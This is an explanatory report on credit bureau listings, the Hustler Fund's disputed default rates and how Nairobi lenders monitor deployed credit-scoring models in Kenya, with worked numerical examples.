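A borrower can dispute an entry at the bureau, which has five working days to mark it as disputed and alert the lender. The lender then has 21 days to investigate, and if it misses the deadline, the bureau must delete the entry. After correcting an error, the bureau notifies every lender that saw it in the previous 12 months. This is a good procedure, but it only helps borrowers who know about the error. Borrowers can check their records with one free report a year from each bureau, and another after a refusal based on bureau data. If a lending app keeps the debt only in its own files, correcting the bureau's record won't help. Nobody seems to have measured how common these errors are in Kenya.

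### Who gets a listing

*Promises and pitfalls of digital credit* (Johnen, Parlasca and Mußhoff, *PLOS ONE*, 2021) is the main study of default and blacklisting among Kenyan borrowers. It uses three national household surveys, but only the last, from late 2018, asked about defaults and listings in the previous 12 months. Of the 8,267 adults in that survey, 2,194 had borrowed during that period. In the table, formal lenders are banks and government, and semi-formal lenders are microfinance institutions, savings cooperatives and registered savings groups. Some borrowers had more than one type of loan.

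| Type of loan | Borrowers in the survey | Defaulted | Share of defaults reported to a bureau | Borrowers with a new listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 1,224 | 13.8% | 38.4% | 5.3% |
| Formal | 359 | 6.4% | 22.7% | 1.4% |
| Semi-formal | 1,129 | 7.1% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

Digital loans accounted for 90% of all listings. Digital borrowers defaulted more often, and their lenders seem to have reported a larger share of the defaults. If digital lenders had reported defaults at the formal lenders' rate, 3.1% of their borrowers would have had a listing instead of 5.3%. But the sample included only about 23 people who had defaulted on a formal loan, so chance could explain the difference in reporting between digital and formal lenders. The difference between digital and semi-formal lenders is far too large to be explained by chance.

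Digital borrowers were poorer than formal borrowers, with an average monthly income of about KSh 17,000 against KSh 31,000. A quarter of their households had gone without medicine in the past year, compared with 14% for formal borrowers. But semi-formal borrowers had similar incomes to digital borrowers and defaulted half as often. Johnen and colleagues therefore doubt that riskier customers fully explain the defaults, and suggest that high fees, confusing terms and deliberate default may also contribute. They don't compare borrowers who had a listing with those who didn't. Among digital borrowers in Gubbins and Totolo's 2017 survey, default was most common for rural men under 30 (almost one in five) and least common for urban men of the same age (6.3%).

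These surveys count only the listings that people know about and admit to. Johnen and colleagues didn't test whether borrowers knew their status, but the 2017 figures suggest that many did not. About 35% of Kenya's 20 million adult phone owners, or some 7 million people, had taken a digital loan. Only about 8% of these borrowers, fewer than 600,000 people, said that a lender had reported them, while TransUnion alone had 2.7 million negative reports on digital loans. Some people may have had several reports, and others may have been ashamed to mention one, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

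### How a bad month becomes a bad record

The tailor's report doesn't mention her illness or her recovery, so the next lender has to treat the default as evidence of what kind of borrower she is. To see how strong that evidence is, suppose that 900 of 1,000 borrowers are reliable and default only because of shocks, with 5% defaulting in an ordinary year and 15% in a drought. The other 100 are unreliable, and half of them default in any year. Every default leads to a listing.

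| | After an ordinary year | After a drought |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable borrowers with a listing | 45 | 135 |
| Unreliable borrowers with a listing | 50 | 50 |
| Share of listed borrowers who are reliable | 47% | 73% |
| Default rate if they all borrowed again in an ordinary year | 28.7% | 17.2% |

Both default rates are far above the 9.1% break-even rate for a 10% fee. A lender that knows only that someone is listed is therefore right to refuse them a loan, even though nearly half of listed people would default only 5% of the time. After a drought, almost three quarters of listed people are this reliable, so a listing is much weaker evidence against any one of them.

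Since credit reports include dates, lenders could give less weight to defaults from drought months. To know how much less, they would need to see how people who defaulted in those months repay later loans. But a listing can lead every lender to refuse these borrowers, and the problem of selective labels then affects the whole market, because no lender can observe whether they would repay.

The record is also likely to be one-sided. Johnen and colleagues point out that lenders have good reason to report defaulters, because the threat of a listing encourages repayment, but less reason to report good customers, whom competitors might then try to win over. If a lender reports a woman's one default but not the nine loans she repaid, her record shows only the default. This may help explain why few people have moved from digital loans to bank credit. The share of adults who had borrowed digitally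 rose from zero in 2012 to more than 21% in 2018, while the share with formal loans hardly changed.

### One household, two shocks

In May of the following year, the tailor's son needs treatment that costs KSh 3,000. Her business has recovered and she has paid the old debt, but she doesn't have enough cash for the treatment. The table compares what happens to her with and without a listing, using invented costs.

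| | Without a listing | With a listing |
|---|---|---|
| How she pays for the treatment | Borrows KSh 3,000 from another lender at 7.5% | Sells cloth worth KSh 5,000 for KSh 3,000 |
| Income lost because she has less cloth | None | KSh 1,000 a month for two months |
| Total cost beyond the treatment | KSh 225 | KSh 4,000 |
| New bureau record | A repaid loan, if the lender reports it | None |
| Sales in her M-Pesa records | As usual | Lower for two months |

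The listing costs her KSh 3,775 and also affects her future scores. She has no new repaid loan to set against the old default, and her M-Pesa sales have fallen, so even a lender that ignores the bureau will probably give her a lower score. She also has less stock to sell if something else goes wrong, so by refusing her as too risky, lenders have made her more likely to default.

This is a bad case, and many people in her position would get help from relatives. In the M-Shwari study, gaining access to credit made households only somewhat less likely to cut spending after a shock, though losing credit a household already relies on could have a larger effect.

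### The case for listings

In the example above, the default rate among all 1,000 borrowers is 9.5% in an ordinary year, which is over the break-even limit, so a lender that couldn't tell them apart would lose money by lending to them all. If it excludes the 95 people with a listing, the default rate among the other 905 falls to 7.5% and lending to them becomes profitable. Deleting the records would help the 45 reliable people who had bad luck, but it could leave everyone else without loans.

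Listings also give people a reason to repay. Digital lenders usually have no collateral, and suing over KSh 2,000 would cost more than the debt. But the pressure falls on people who have no money too. In Gubbins and Totolo's survey, about a third of digital borrowers had repaid a loan by borrowing more, buying less food, skipping school fees, selling assets or going without medical treatment. About half of the most vulnerable borrowers had done so.

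Default listings are much less useful for stopping people from borrowing from many lenders at once. If the tailor had taken loans from five apps in the first week of March, and all of them had waited as long as M-Shwari to report her, none would have seen a default until the end of June. To prevent such borrowing, lenders would have to report new loans promptly, including loans being repaid on time. Kenya has allowed them to share such information since 2013.

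In Guatemala, a microfinance lender began using a credit bureau branch by branch without telling its borrowers, and researchers later taught a random group of them how the bureau worked. De Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet (2010), in *The Supply- and Demand-Side Impacts of Credit Market Information*, found that the bureau made lending considerably more efficient, but that weaker borrowers lost out while good ones benefited. The efficiency gains were larger when borrowers understood the system.

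Chile tried the opposite in 2012, when a law made bureaus stop reporting defaults for 2.8 million people, or 21% of adults. In *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, Liberman, Neilson, Opazo and colleagues (2018) used machine learning to estimate how risky each bank borrower would look with and without the deleted records. People who looked safer after the deletion borrowed 11.8% more. People who looked riskier, because lenders could no longer distinguish them from defaulters, borrowed 6.4% less. Total borrowing fell by 3.5%. Among non-defaulters, apparent risk rose most for poor people with short credit histories.

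This is strong evidence that deleting records harms some people, including some who are poor. But the harm from Kenya's KSh 1,000 limit may be smaller, because Chile's law covered debts of up to 2.5 million pesos, about $5,000, and a default on a $5,000 debt is probably more informative than one on a $2 loan.

A listing can also make it harder to find work. In *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information*, Bos, Breza and Liberman (2018) found that one more year with a default on record reduced employment in Sweden by 3 percentage points. Kenya's regulations let employers that subscribe to a bureau check job applicants, and the central bank's list of complaints includes the cost of clearance reports for young people looking for their first job. If her listing kept the tailor from getting a job, she would be less able to repay, but no lender's accounts would show the lost income.

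### Changes to the rules

Kenya has changed what lenders can report several times.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2010 | Banks begin sharing records of bad loans |
| 2013 | The system adds good loans and microfinance banks |
| April 2020 | Ban on listings for KSh 1,000 or less; unregulated lenders can no longer report |
| October 2021 to September 2022 | No listings for loans under KSh 5 million that go bad in this period |
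| March 2022 | The central bank starts licensing digital lenders |
| November 2022 to May 2023 | Repair scheme for mobile loans |
| August 2025 | Draft rules for all lenders that don't take deposits |
| May 2026 | The central bank recommends adopting the revised rules |

Under the 2020 rules, people already listed for less than KSh 1,000 would also come off the list, according to Business Today's *Kenyans Delisted from CRBs as CBK Seeks Taming Shylocking*. The central bank had received many complaints about unregulated lenders, as ITWeb Africa reports in *Kenya's unregulated digital lenders must go it alone*, and the bank later accused them of using listings to harass borrowers. When the bureaus deleted these lenders' records, they may also have deleted records of repaid loans. A customer who had repaid an app for years would then have lost her only formal credit history.

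The KSh 1,000 limit exempts many first loans, since people near M-Shwari's cut-off borrowed an average of KSh 480. Alushula (2022) reports in *Central Bank rescues borrowers from fangs of digital loan sharks* that the same limit applies to the digital lenders that came under regulation that year.

The 12-month pause on negative listings, announced in the Central Bank of Kenya's *Suspension of the Listing of Negative Credit Information for Borrowers*, gave people time to recover from the pandemic. It also left defaults on small loans out of the bureau data, so a model trained on that year's listings would classify those borrowers as not having defaulted.

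The repair scheme required banks and microfinance banks to write off at least half of any mobile loan with a term of 30 days or less that was in default at the end of October 2022, and to change the borrower's status to performing at once. The borrower then had until 31 May 2023 to pay the rest, which for the average debt was about KSh 3,550. After that, the borrower's status depended on how well they had kept to the repayment plan. Someone who had defaulted but repaid in full in September 2022 got no discount and still had the default on file for five years, while someone who had paid nothing returned to good standing immediately.

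The central bank expected the scheme to help all 4.2 million borrowers. Its circular to bank chief executives required monthly reports on repayments and write-offs. It should therefore know how many people completed their plans, but it doesn't appear to have published the results. The government's Hustler Fund, which opened the same month, does not list defaulters at all.

The newest proposed rules would extend regulation from digital lenders to nearly all non-bank lenders that don't take deposits. The central bank published a draft on 7 August 2025, according to Afriwise's *The Draft Central Bank of Kenya (Non-Deposit Taking Credit Providers) Regulations, 2025*. The Central Bank of Kenya's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (May 2026) recommends adopting a revised version, which would replace the 2022 rules for digital lenders once published. The revised version has sections on sharing credit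 information, assessing applicants and handling bad loans, and it includes an enforceable code of conduct.

The statement does not estimate how these rules would affect borrowers. According to its cost-benefit analysis, they "will not impact the Public" and will affect only banks that break banking law. But the draft from the Central Bank of Kenya (2025) exempts licensed banks, so this passage was probably written for different regulations.

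No study seems to have measured how any of the changes since 2020 affected repayment or access to credit in Kenya. Researchers could use the KSh 1,000 limit as a fairly simple way to do this. A borrower who owes KSh 1,010 can be blacklisted but one who owes KSh 990 can't, so they could compare how people on either side of the limit repay and borrow afterwards. The comparison would be less reliable if borrowers had learned the rule, because someone who owed KSh 1,200 could then avoid blacklisting by repaying KSh 200.

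## The Hustler Fund: a lender with a different goal

In November 2022 Kenya's government began lending by phone to people whom commercial lenders' scores excluded. Its Financial Inclusion Fund is commonly called the Hustler Fund, after President William Ruto's campaign term for small traders and casual workers. By July 2026 it had lent KSh 90 billion to 28 million borrowers, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Figures for the unpaid share of its lending range from 15% to 68%, depending on the source and date.

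### Almost free credit

The money comes from the government, passes through two banks, KCB and Family Bank, and reaches borrowers through three phone companies, Safaricom, Airtel and Telkom. *Failing the Hustlers* (2025), a report by the Kenya Human Rights Commission, a civil rights group, describes the terms and calls for the fund's abolition. Any adult citizen can apply with a national ID, a mobile money account and a SIM card that has been in use for more than 30 days. Limits on personal loans start as low as KSh 500 for 14 days and can rise to KSh 50,000.

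Interest is 8% a year, rising to 9.5% from day 15. After 30 days of default, the borrower loses her credit score and the fund freezes her account. The fund puts 5% of every loan into savings, most of it into a pension. A woman who borrows KSh 500 therefore receives KSh 475, and she cannot withdraw KSh 17.50 of the remaining KSh 25 until she retires, even in an emergency.

The interest on KSh 500 for 14 days is about KSh 1.50, or 0.3% of the loan. Under the break-even rule, a lender charging that much loses money if more than 0.3% of its loans default, compared with 7.0% for M-Shwari. One default cancels the interest on about 326 repaid loans. The fund's regulations call for "commercially viable" products, but no scoring model could have made first loans viable at this price.

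### What the score left out

The phone company engineer who warned Mwesigwa and colleagues about reissued phone numbers also told them how the fund's score was developed. He said existing scores excluded most of the population, and some people qualified for only KSh 100. The designers therefore left out betting and account turnover, which commercial lenders take seriously. The fund also didn't report defaulters to the credit bureaus, a policy the president announced.

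Without the betting data, the fund could lend to many young people whom other lenders would score lower. Leaving out turnover helped people who are paid in cash. It may have reduced accuracy only a little, since high turnover had predicted repayment poorly in Moonshot's first model. The engineer said repayment would still count when people applied for another loan. His account is the main public evidence on the score, because the Kenya Human Rights Commission found the appraisal criteria unclear.

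### One fund, many default rates

The best-known figure is the Kenya Human Rights Commission's default rate of 68.3%. The summary of the commission's report dates this to December 2023, and *Why civil society wants Hustler Fund scrapped* (Kajilwa, 2025) repeats that date. But the body of the report gives December 2022, when the fund was three weeks old. The underlying data cover 14 to 20 December, a week in which the repayment rate fell from 59% to 32%. The first loans fell due on 14 December, so by the 20th no loan was more than six days late. If the calculation also included loans that weren't yet due, some of the 68.3% wasn't late.

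The Kenya Human Rights Commission nevertheless treated all of it as lost, and wrote that KSh 340 of every KSh 500 had been lost. It then added the government's borrowing and running costs and subtracted the 8% interest to get a total cost to taxpayers of 71.5%. This adds annual rates to a share of two-week loans, so the total has no clear meaning. The minister responsible, Wycliffe Oparanya, correctly objected that the report had generalised from the fund's first month (Kenyans.co.ke, *Govt Defends Hustler Fund Against KHRC Report Alleging Failure*, 2025).

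A hypothetical example shows how widely accurate figures can differ. Suppose 100 people each borrow KSh 500. Twenty repay on time, 20 repay a week late and 60 never repay. The 40 who repaid then each take out ten loans of KSh 1,000. Each has repaid the first nine, and the tenth isn't due yet.

| Measure | Rate |
|---|---|
| First loans unpaid the day after they were due | 80% |
| Borrowers who never repaid | 60% |
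| Outstanding balance that is long overdue | 43% |
| All money ever lent that is still unpaid | 16% |
| All loans that went bad | 12% |

If the same 40 people borrow and repay ten more times, the unpaid share of all lending falls from 16% to 8%, even though the other 60 still owe everything they borrowed.

The fund's figures follow this pattern. The Auditor-General found that by June 2023 it had lent KSh 32.0 billion, of which KSh 10.95 billion was unpaid. These amounts put the unpaid share at 34%, though the Kenya Human Rights Commission gives it as 32.4%. Loans more than 90 days overdue made up 78% of the outstanding principal. There were 14.2 million of these loans, averaging KSh 579, so most were probably first loans.

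The number of loans also gives a rough estimate of how many borrowers defaulted. The fund had about 21 million borrowers a little later, when its total lending had reached KSh 36 billion. If each of the 14.2 million loans in long default belonged to a different person, about two thirds of borrowers were in long default. The 68.3% figure was badly measured but happened to be close to this better estimate. The estimate also suggests that the engineer was counting people or first loans when he put repayment "well below 40%", against about 60% for the industry.

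| Date | Rate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 68% | Unpaid loans, none more than six days late |
| June 2023 | About two thirds | Borrowers with a loan over 90 days late (estimated above) |
| June 2023 | 78% | Outstanding principal over 90 days late |
| June 2023 | 34% | All money ever lent that was unpaid |
| April 2026 | 15% | All money ever lent that was unpaid |

The last row uses government figures from People Daily's *JB Muturi demands forensic audit of Hustler Fund* (2026) of KSh 83 billion lent and KSh 12.5 billion unpaid. The unpaid share fell by more than half after June 2023 because the fund lent another KSh 51 billion and got nearly all of it back, although the unpaid amount grew by about KSh 1.5 billion. Presumably most of the new money went to people who had already repaid. This suggests the fund's repeat lending works quite well.

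The amount of old debt hardly changed. In June 2024 borrowers owed KSh 13.57 billion, including KSh 8.7 billion that had been in default for over a year, according to Eastleigh Voice's *Hustler, Uwezo, and other funds struggle with billions in unpaid loans*. A year earlier, slightly less, KSh 8.2 billion, was over 90 days late. The total owed later fell to KSh 12.5 billion, which may reflect repayments, but accounting changes may also have contributed. In the year to June 2025, auditors found 386,735 accounts that the fund had closed while the borrowers still owed a total of KSh 377.5 million.

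The government prefers to count good payers. In 2025 Susan Auma Mang'eni, the senior official in charge of small business, spoke of 5 million people paying "really well", or 19% of 26 million borrowers. By July 2026 the ministry counted 4.5 million people with A or B credit scores, or 16% of 28 million borrowers, and about 10 million who had borrowed again.

### Four explanations for the defaults

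Leaving out betting and turnover may have made it harder to spot bad risks. The omission could raise defaults only by letting in people whom the fund would otherwise have refused or lent less. This explanation therefore overlaps with the idea that the fund's borrowers were poorer. Mang'eni compared their incomes to a lottery: "today they get something, tomorrow they don't". Many could have meant to repay but had no money on day 14, a deadline that the Kenya Human Rights Commission considers unrealistic. The fund has published no figures on borrowers' incomes that would show how common this was.

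The promise not to report defaulters may have contributed to defaults, even though it made little legal difference to first loans. Interest can't exceed the principal, so a KSh 500 debt can never grow beyond the KSh 1,000 limit for listings, and the fund could not have listed these borrowers. But many borrowers probably didn't know about the limit and heard the president say that nothing would happen to them.

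They also had little to lose by being cut off. Borrowing KSh 500 from M-Shwari costs KSh 37.50, about KSh 36 more than from the fund. Someone who keeps the KSh 500 therefore gains more than she loses, unless she expects to need about 14 more loans of that size. The prospect of a higher limit would make repaying more worthwhile, but only for people who believed they would get one.

The Kenya Human Rights Commission emphasizes politics, reporting a growing belief that the loans were a reward for voting for the government and that nobody had to repay them. The engineer said that the businesses involved had also treated the fund "as a political promise, not as a business decision". The political explanation is plausible, but the commission interviewed a hand-picked group of borrowers and officials and did not measure how many people held the belief.

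Repayment rates vary widely among Kenya's other government funds, so government money alone doesn't explain much about whether people repay. The Women Enterprise Fund collected 92% of what it lent over five years and the Youth Enterprise Development Fund 78%, rates the Kenya Human Rights Commission compared with the Hustler Fund's first month. Measured the same way, as money repaid divided by money lent, the Hustler Fund had reached about 86% by April 2026. This measure favors the Hustler Fund, because its borrowers can borrow and repay the same KSh 500 many times a year. At a third government fund, Uwezo, repayment was only about 41%.

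Fraud may account for some of the losses. Justin Muturi, a former attorney general who had campaigned for the fund, now suspects ghost borrowers. The latest audit found 104,631 loans to people whose ID numbers were missing from the database, but these were worth only KSh 116 million, about 1% of the unpaid total.

### How to tell the explanations apart

The president launched the fund nationwide on a single day, with a new score, new borrowers and a promise not to list defaulters. If the engineer's figures are right, the fund's repayment rate was more than 20 percentage points below the industry's. Poverty could explain the whole gap, the promise not to list defaulters could, or each could explain half. A single national repayment rate fits all three explanations equally well.

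The fund could use data it and its partners already hold to test the effect of leaving betting and turnover out of its score. Because it lent to almost everyone, it largely avoids the problem of selective labels. It could take each borrower's records from before their first loan, add the two features to the score, and measure how much better the new score identifies defaulters. If the AUC barely rises, leaving the features out did little harm.

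The phone companies could investigate whether borrowers were too poor to repay or unwilling to by checking how many defaulters had KSh 500 in their accounts when the loan fell due, or soon after. Having the money doesn't prove that a person could spare it, since it might have been for rent. But if most defaulters received several thousand shillings that week and repaid another lender, poverty would be unlikely to explain the defaults.

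Measuring the effects of listing and politics on repayment requires an experiment. The fund could tell a random half of customers borrowing more than KSh 1,000 that it will report defaults, then compare repayment between the two halves. It could also vary the reminders, with some describing the loan as money owed to a bank and others as money the next trader is waiting for. Comparing districts by how they voted would be cheaper but harder to interpret, because the president's supporters might feel either more entitled to the money or more obliged to return it.

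The government has already had chances to do this. Nation reports a threat to blacklist defaulters, and Beja's *State introduces incentive to boost Hustler Fund repayment amid growing defaults* describes a later incentive for repayment. Introducing either policy in some counties a few months before the rest would help show whether it affects repayment. If it starts everywhere at once, any change in repayment will again have several possible causes.

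### What would count as success?

The fund's purpose was to reach people whom other lenders considered too risky, so a high default rate doesn't by itself mean that it failed. The KSh 12.5 billion unpaid works out to KSh 1,250 for each of the 10 million people who repaid and borrowed again. That might be a reasonable price for bringing a trader into the financial system, but not if she could already borrow from M-Shwari.

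The regulations set six objectives, including wider access to credit "for economic growth and job creation", responsible lending, and health insurance and pensions for a larger number of informal workers. None has a numerical target or a deadline. The Kenya Human Rights Commission found no clear criteria for judging performance and no published breakdown of repayment by region or sector.

The figures the government does publish mostly measure volume. Mang'eni put Kenya's workforce at almost 17 million informal workers and 3.5 million formal ones. The fund's 28 million borrowers outnumber the two groups combined, so many of them can't be the excluded traders it was meant for. However, in allAfrica's account of the June 2026 budget speech, the treasury minister spoke of 28 million "accounts", which may not be the same as people. The ministry also cites KSh 7 billion in savings as a sign of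 progress, but the automatic 5% deduction on KSh 90 billion of loans would produce KSh 4.5 billion of that even if nobody had chosen to save.

Two other claims come closer to measuring inclusion. The president says that the fund has helped about 2 million people leave the credit bureaus' blacklist and that nearly 1 million now qualify for loans of up to KSh 150,000 (Kamau, 2026, *Ruto*). But the central bank's credit repair scheme began in the same month as the fund, so it is unclear how many of the 2 million left the blacklist because of the fund. Qualifying for a larger loan from the fund also doesn't show that a bank would lend to the same person.

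A direct measure would follow people whom other lenders had refused before they joined the fund, and check two years later how many could borrow elsewhere and how their businesses were doing. This would require reliable records of who borrowed, but the audit for 2023/24 found KSh 31 million in loans to people registered as underage or not yet born, according to Citizen Digital's *Audit uncovers Ksh. 31M Hustler Fund loans to "unborn", underage customers*.

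Other lenders would also have to see the records. Oparanya says the fund has created credit histories for over 26 million people. But the head of a Kenyan data exchange told Mwesigwa and colleagues that the industry still needed Hustler Fund loan details, among other data. If banks can't see those details, they can't tell a trader who has repaid the fund 20 times from one who has never borrowed.

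## Nairobi's scoring teams: how deployed models are watched

Nobody could tell from the Hustler Fund's national repayment rate which of the fund's many changes had caused the defaults. Commercial lenders face a smaller version of this problem every month. When defaults rise, someone has to work out whether the model has failed, the customers have changed, or it was a bad month for borrowers generally.

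The fullest account of how Kenyan lenders monitor deployed models comes from fieldwork by Mwesigwa and colleagues between February and November 2025. Mwesigwa lived in Nairobi, followed four start-ups and interviewed 30 people, including data scientists, bankers, consultants and policy specialists. One of the start-ups, given the pseudonym Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese AI company), had 10 to 20 staff, and the others had fewer than ten. Mwesigwa saw only part of their work, and outsiders can't check most of what the teams told him about their models.

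### Choosing features and updating models

Teams choose features largely by reading transaction records. A member of Moonshot's team once spent four hours going through transactions by hand to see how people earned their money, whether they saved and whether they bet. Teams then test which features correlate with repayment and which duplicate one another. One data scientist called this a set of "cool tricks" that relied on "non-scalable manual checks". The Moonshot team member thought that companies boasting of thousands of features were doing a "PR exercise".

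The manual checks matter because plausible assumptions can be wrong. Some teams assumed that savers repay and people who bet don't, then found cases where this didn't hold. Moonshot's team says it has found another feature that lets the model account for betting without marking down everyone who bets, a penalty that would affect many young people. The team keeps this feature secret, so nobody else can tell whether it is fairer or just picks out the same people indirectly.

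Moonshot's first application model treated high cash flow as a sign of creditworthiness, and repayment was only about 20%. A failure that large shows up quickly. If a model's true default rate were 10%, five or more of the first ten loans would default only about 0.2% of the time, so a pilot of ten loans would have been enough to reveal the problem. The team later relied more on user surveys and focus groups to learn how borrowers decide whom to pay. Ordinary drift is much harder to detect because it may move the default rate by only a few percentage points.

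Lenders also have many models to watch. One large bank had at least 25 and Moonshot at least 15, because each product, from seven-day loans to car loans, needs its own. The bank updated all its behavioural models once a month. Moonshot updated its models less regularly, and its team argued that sound assumptions about borrowers' psychology mattered more than constant updates.

Scoring teams elsewhere have long taken a similar approach. Gayler (2006), writing in *Comment* from experience as a credit scoring consultant, explains that practitioners prefer simple models because they expect simple relationships to last. They include a combination of features only if they have some reason to believe in it. During the Chinese lending squeeze, the lender's machine-learning score held up better than plain regressions did, which is evidence against this preference. But that score used only 20 variables,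 so it isn't evidence against keeping the list of features short.

### A Gini of 80% and defaults of 15% or more

When Mwesigwa and colleagues asked how teams judge a model, people consistently mentioned the Gini. A data scientist at a large bank expected about 0.6 from a good behavioural model and at least 0.3 from a decent application model, which uses less data. At the launch of a new Moonshot score, the chief technology officer said it was 80% better than the competition at telling good borrowers from bad, but he didn't name the competing scores. If he meant the Gini, Moonshot's would be 0.54 against a rival at 0.30 and an extraordinary 0.90 against a rival at 0.50.

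A product lead with two decades in banking was less impressed by such figures. His scorecards tended to show a Gini of 80% to 85%, but when the bank used them to lend, 15% to 30% of the loans defaulted. Mwesigwa and colleagues infer that a Gini this high should typically produce defaults of 3% to 6%, and that the defaults he saw imply a true Gini of at most 25%.

This inference is mistaken because a Gini doesn't imply any particular default rate. Like the AUC, it measures only how well the model ranks defaulters against repayers, regardless of how many there are of each. Suppose a score only marks people as risky or not, and flags 90% of those who will default and 10% of those who will repay. The Gini of a two-value score is the difference between these shares, here 0.80. The table applies this score to two groups of 1,000 applicants.

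| | Few defaulters | Many defaulters |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would default | 30 | 300 |
| Defaulters flagged | 27 | 270 |
| Repayers flagged | 97 | 70 |
| Gini | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Default rate if the lender accepts everyone | 3% | 30% |
| Default rate if it refuses those flagged | 0.3% | 4.5% |

The same Gini is compatible with default rates from 0.3% to 30%, depending on who applies and whom the lender refuses.

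The banker still had good reason to be suspicious. Even if 30% of applicants would have defaulted, a lender that used this score to refuse people should have had a default rate of about 4.5%, not 15% or more. Either his bank approved many applicants the scorecard rated as risky, or the scorecard ranked new applicants much less accurately than expected from its Gini. He and a colleague suspected poor data from the credit bureaus and the banks' own records. Somebody may also have calculated the Gini on the loans used to build the model.

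Mixing new and returning customers can also inflate a Gini. The same banker expected 20% to 30% of new mass-market borrowers to default, and said lenders "use the good customers to take care of the bad customers". Suppose 100 new customers each borrow KSh 1,000 with a 10% fee, and 20 default. The lender loses KSh 12,000. If the other 80 keep borrowing and 5% of them default each time, the lender earns KSh 3,600 on the next round and recovers its loss after four repeat rounds.

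If one test combines 100 of the new loans with 300 of the repeat loans, new customers make up 57% of the defaulters but only 22% of the repayers. A score based only on whether somebody had borrowed before would get a Gini of 0.35. This is above the data scientist's minimum for a decent application model, even though the score couldn't rank new applicants against each other at all.

### When the ranking holds and the loans lose money

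A model can also become unprofitable without any fall in its Gini, as in the earlier drought example. Suppose a lender sorts applicants into five equal bands by score, and the default rates in a normal year are 2%, 4%, 8%, 14% and 22%. A shock then doubles the odds of default in every band. The odds are the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment, so in the middle band they rise from 8/92 to 16/92, which raises the default rate from 8% to 14.8%.

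| Band | Default rate, normal year | Default rate after the shock | Profit per KSh 100, normal year | Profit per KSh 100, after the shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (safest) | 2% | 3.9% | +7.8 | +5.7 |
| 2 | 4% | 7.7% | +5.6 | +1.5 |
| 3 | 8% | 14.8% | +1.2 | −6.3 |
| 4 | 14% | 24.6% | −5.4 | −17.0 |
| 5 (riskiest) | 22% | 36.1% | −14.2 | −29.7 |
| All | 10% | 17.4% | −1.0 | −9.2 |

The profits assume a 10% fee and a total loss on every default, which puts the break-even default rate at 9.1%.

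With 100 people in each band, a normal year has 50 defaulters and 450 repayers, which makes 22,500 pairs of one defaulter and one repayer. The model ranks the defaulter as riskier in 16,250 of them (counting ties as half), so the AUC is 0.722. After the shock, it is 0.726.

In the normal year, the lender would accept the three safest bands and earn KSh 4.90 on every KSh 100 lent. After the shock, it would earn KSh 0.30. The third band would now lose money, and without it the lender would earn KSh 3.60. Even a team that tracked overall defaults might conclude that the loans were sound, because the average default rate among the lender's borrowers would have risen from 4.7% to 8.8%, which is still below the break-even rate.

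The repair is simple if the lender knows what has happened. In a logistic regression, doubling everyone's odds adds 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to the constant b₀ and leaves the other weights unchanged, so correcting that one number would make all the predictions accurate again. A drought that hurts farmers more than shopkeepers is harder to correct for because it also changes the ranking of borrowers.

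### Watching the inputs

Mwesigwa and colleagues describe only two routine checks on deployed models, the Gini and regular updating. They don't mention the population stability index, calibration by band or out-of-time tests, though some Nairobi teams may well use them because they are standard tools in credit scoring.

The population stability index, or PSI, measures how far today's applicants differ from the people in the training data. The lender divides a feature, or the score itself, into ranges and calculates

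PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the share of people in range i when the lender built the model and aᵢ is the share now. If nothing has changed, the PSI is zero. By a common rule of thumb, less than 0.1 means little change and more than 0.25 means a large one.

Suppose the phone company introduces a cheap monthly bundle and people stop making large weekly airtime purchases.

| Weekly airtime purchases | Share in training data | Share now | Contribution to PSI |
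|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 50% | 0.10 |
| Medium | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Large | 30% | 10% | 0.22 |

The PSI is 0.32, high enough to trigger an alarm, although nobody has become a worse borrower. The alarm would come within days, because calculating the PSI doesn't require repayment data. That speed also makes it useful for catching technical faults. Gayler warns that lenders keep changing their computer systems for operational reasons, which can suddenly change the quality of the data without notice. If M-Pesa reworded its alerts and a loan app stopped recognising half of them, recorded inflows would collapse and the PSI would rise.

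But the PSI doesn't measure whether applicants with the same inputs still repay at the same rate. In the five-band example, every band still holds 20% of applicants after the shock, so the PSI of the score is zero even though the default rate rises from 10% to 17.4%.

A check on total inflows can also miss changes that offset each other. If a trader's sales fall by KSh 5,000 and her relatives send her an extra KSh 5,000, her total inflow stays the same. A lender might notice the drop in sales if it tracked payments from regular customers separately and could tell those payments from gifts.

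### Comparing predictions with results

Checking calibration by band would reveal the problem in the five-band example directly. The model predicted an 8% default rate for the third band, but the actual rate was 14.8%. With about 150 completed loans in that band, the lender would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting this rise. It would need over 500 for the same chance in the safest band, where defaults rise from 2% to 3.9%. A large lender makes that many loans in a morning, but a small one might have to combine several weeks of loans.

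A band can look well calibrated while the model is wrong about the people in it. If half the borrowers in the third band are farmers who default at 14% and half are shopkeepers who default at 2%, the band's average is still 8%. The check also covers only people who got a loan, so a lender that wants to know about the bands it refuses needs to approve some applicants from them at random.

An out-of-time test, like the telecom study's test on later customers, mainly checks a model before it goes into use. If the test period had good rains and steady trade, passing gives little reason to trust the model in a drought. A lender could keep data from an old crisis for testing, but the customers and products may have changed a lot since then.

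Teams can also make a test less reliable by reusing it. If they try 30 versions of a model on the same test period and keep the one that does best, some of its success will be luck, and they'll need to test it on newer loans to find out how much.

### Four months to a label

All these comparisons require data on who defaulted, and a lender that defines default as 90 days overdue must wait four months to label a 30-day loan. The bank that updates its models every month is therefore always training them on loans at least four months old. A lender that pays out KSh 10 million a month will have lent about another KSh 40 million before it has complete results for the first loans it made during a drought.

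Conventional lenders wait much longer for results, usually a year or more according to Gayler. They also need time to gather enough applications and build the model, so the oldest data are commonly three years old when the model goes into use, and it may then run for another three years. Phone lenders get results sooner, but a failed growing season or a lockdown can still begin and end before those results arrive.

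A lender can get an earlier signal by watching early arrears, meaning loans that are only a few days late. Suppose 20% of loans in the third band are normally a week late, and 40% of those end up 90 days overdue, which gives the usual default rate of 8%. In a drought, the share a week late rises to 30%. The lender can multiply that by the usual 40% and forecast a default rate of 12%, which is above the break-even rate, on day 37 instead of day 120.

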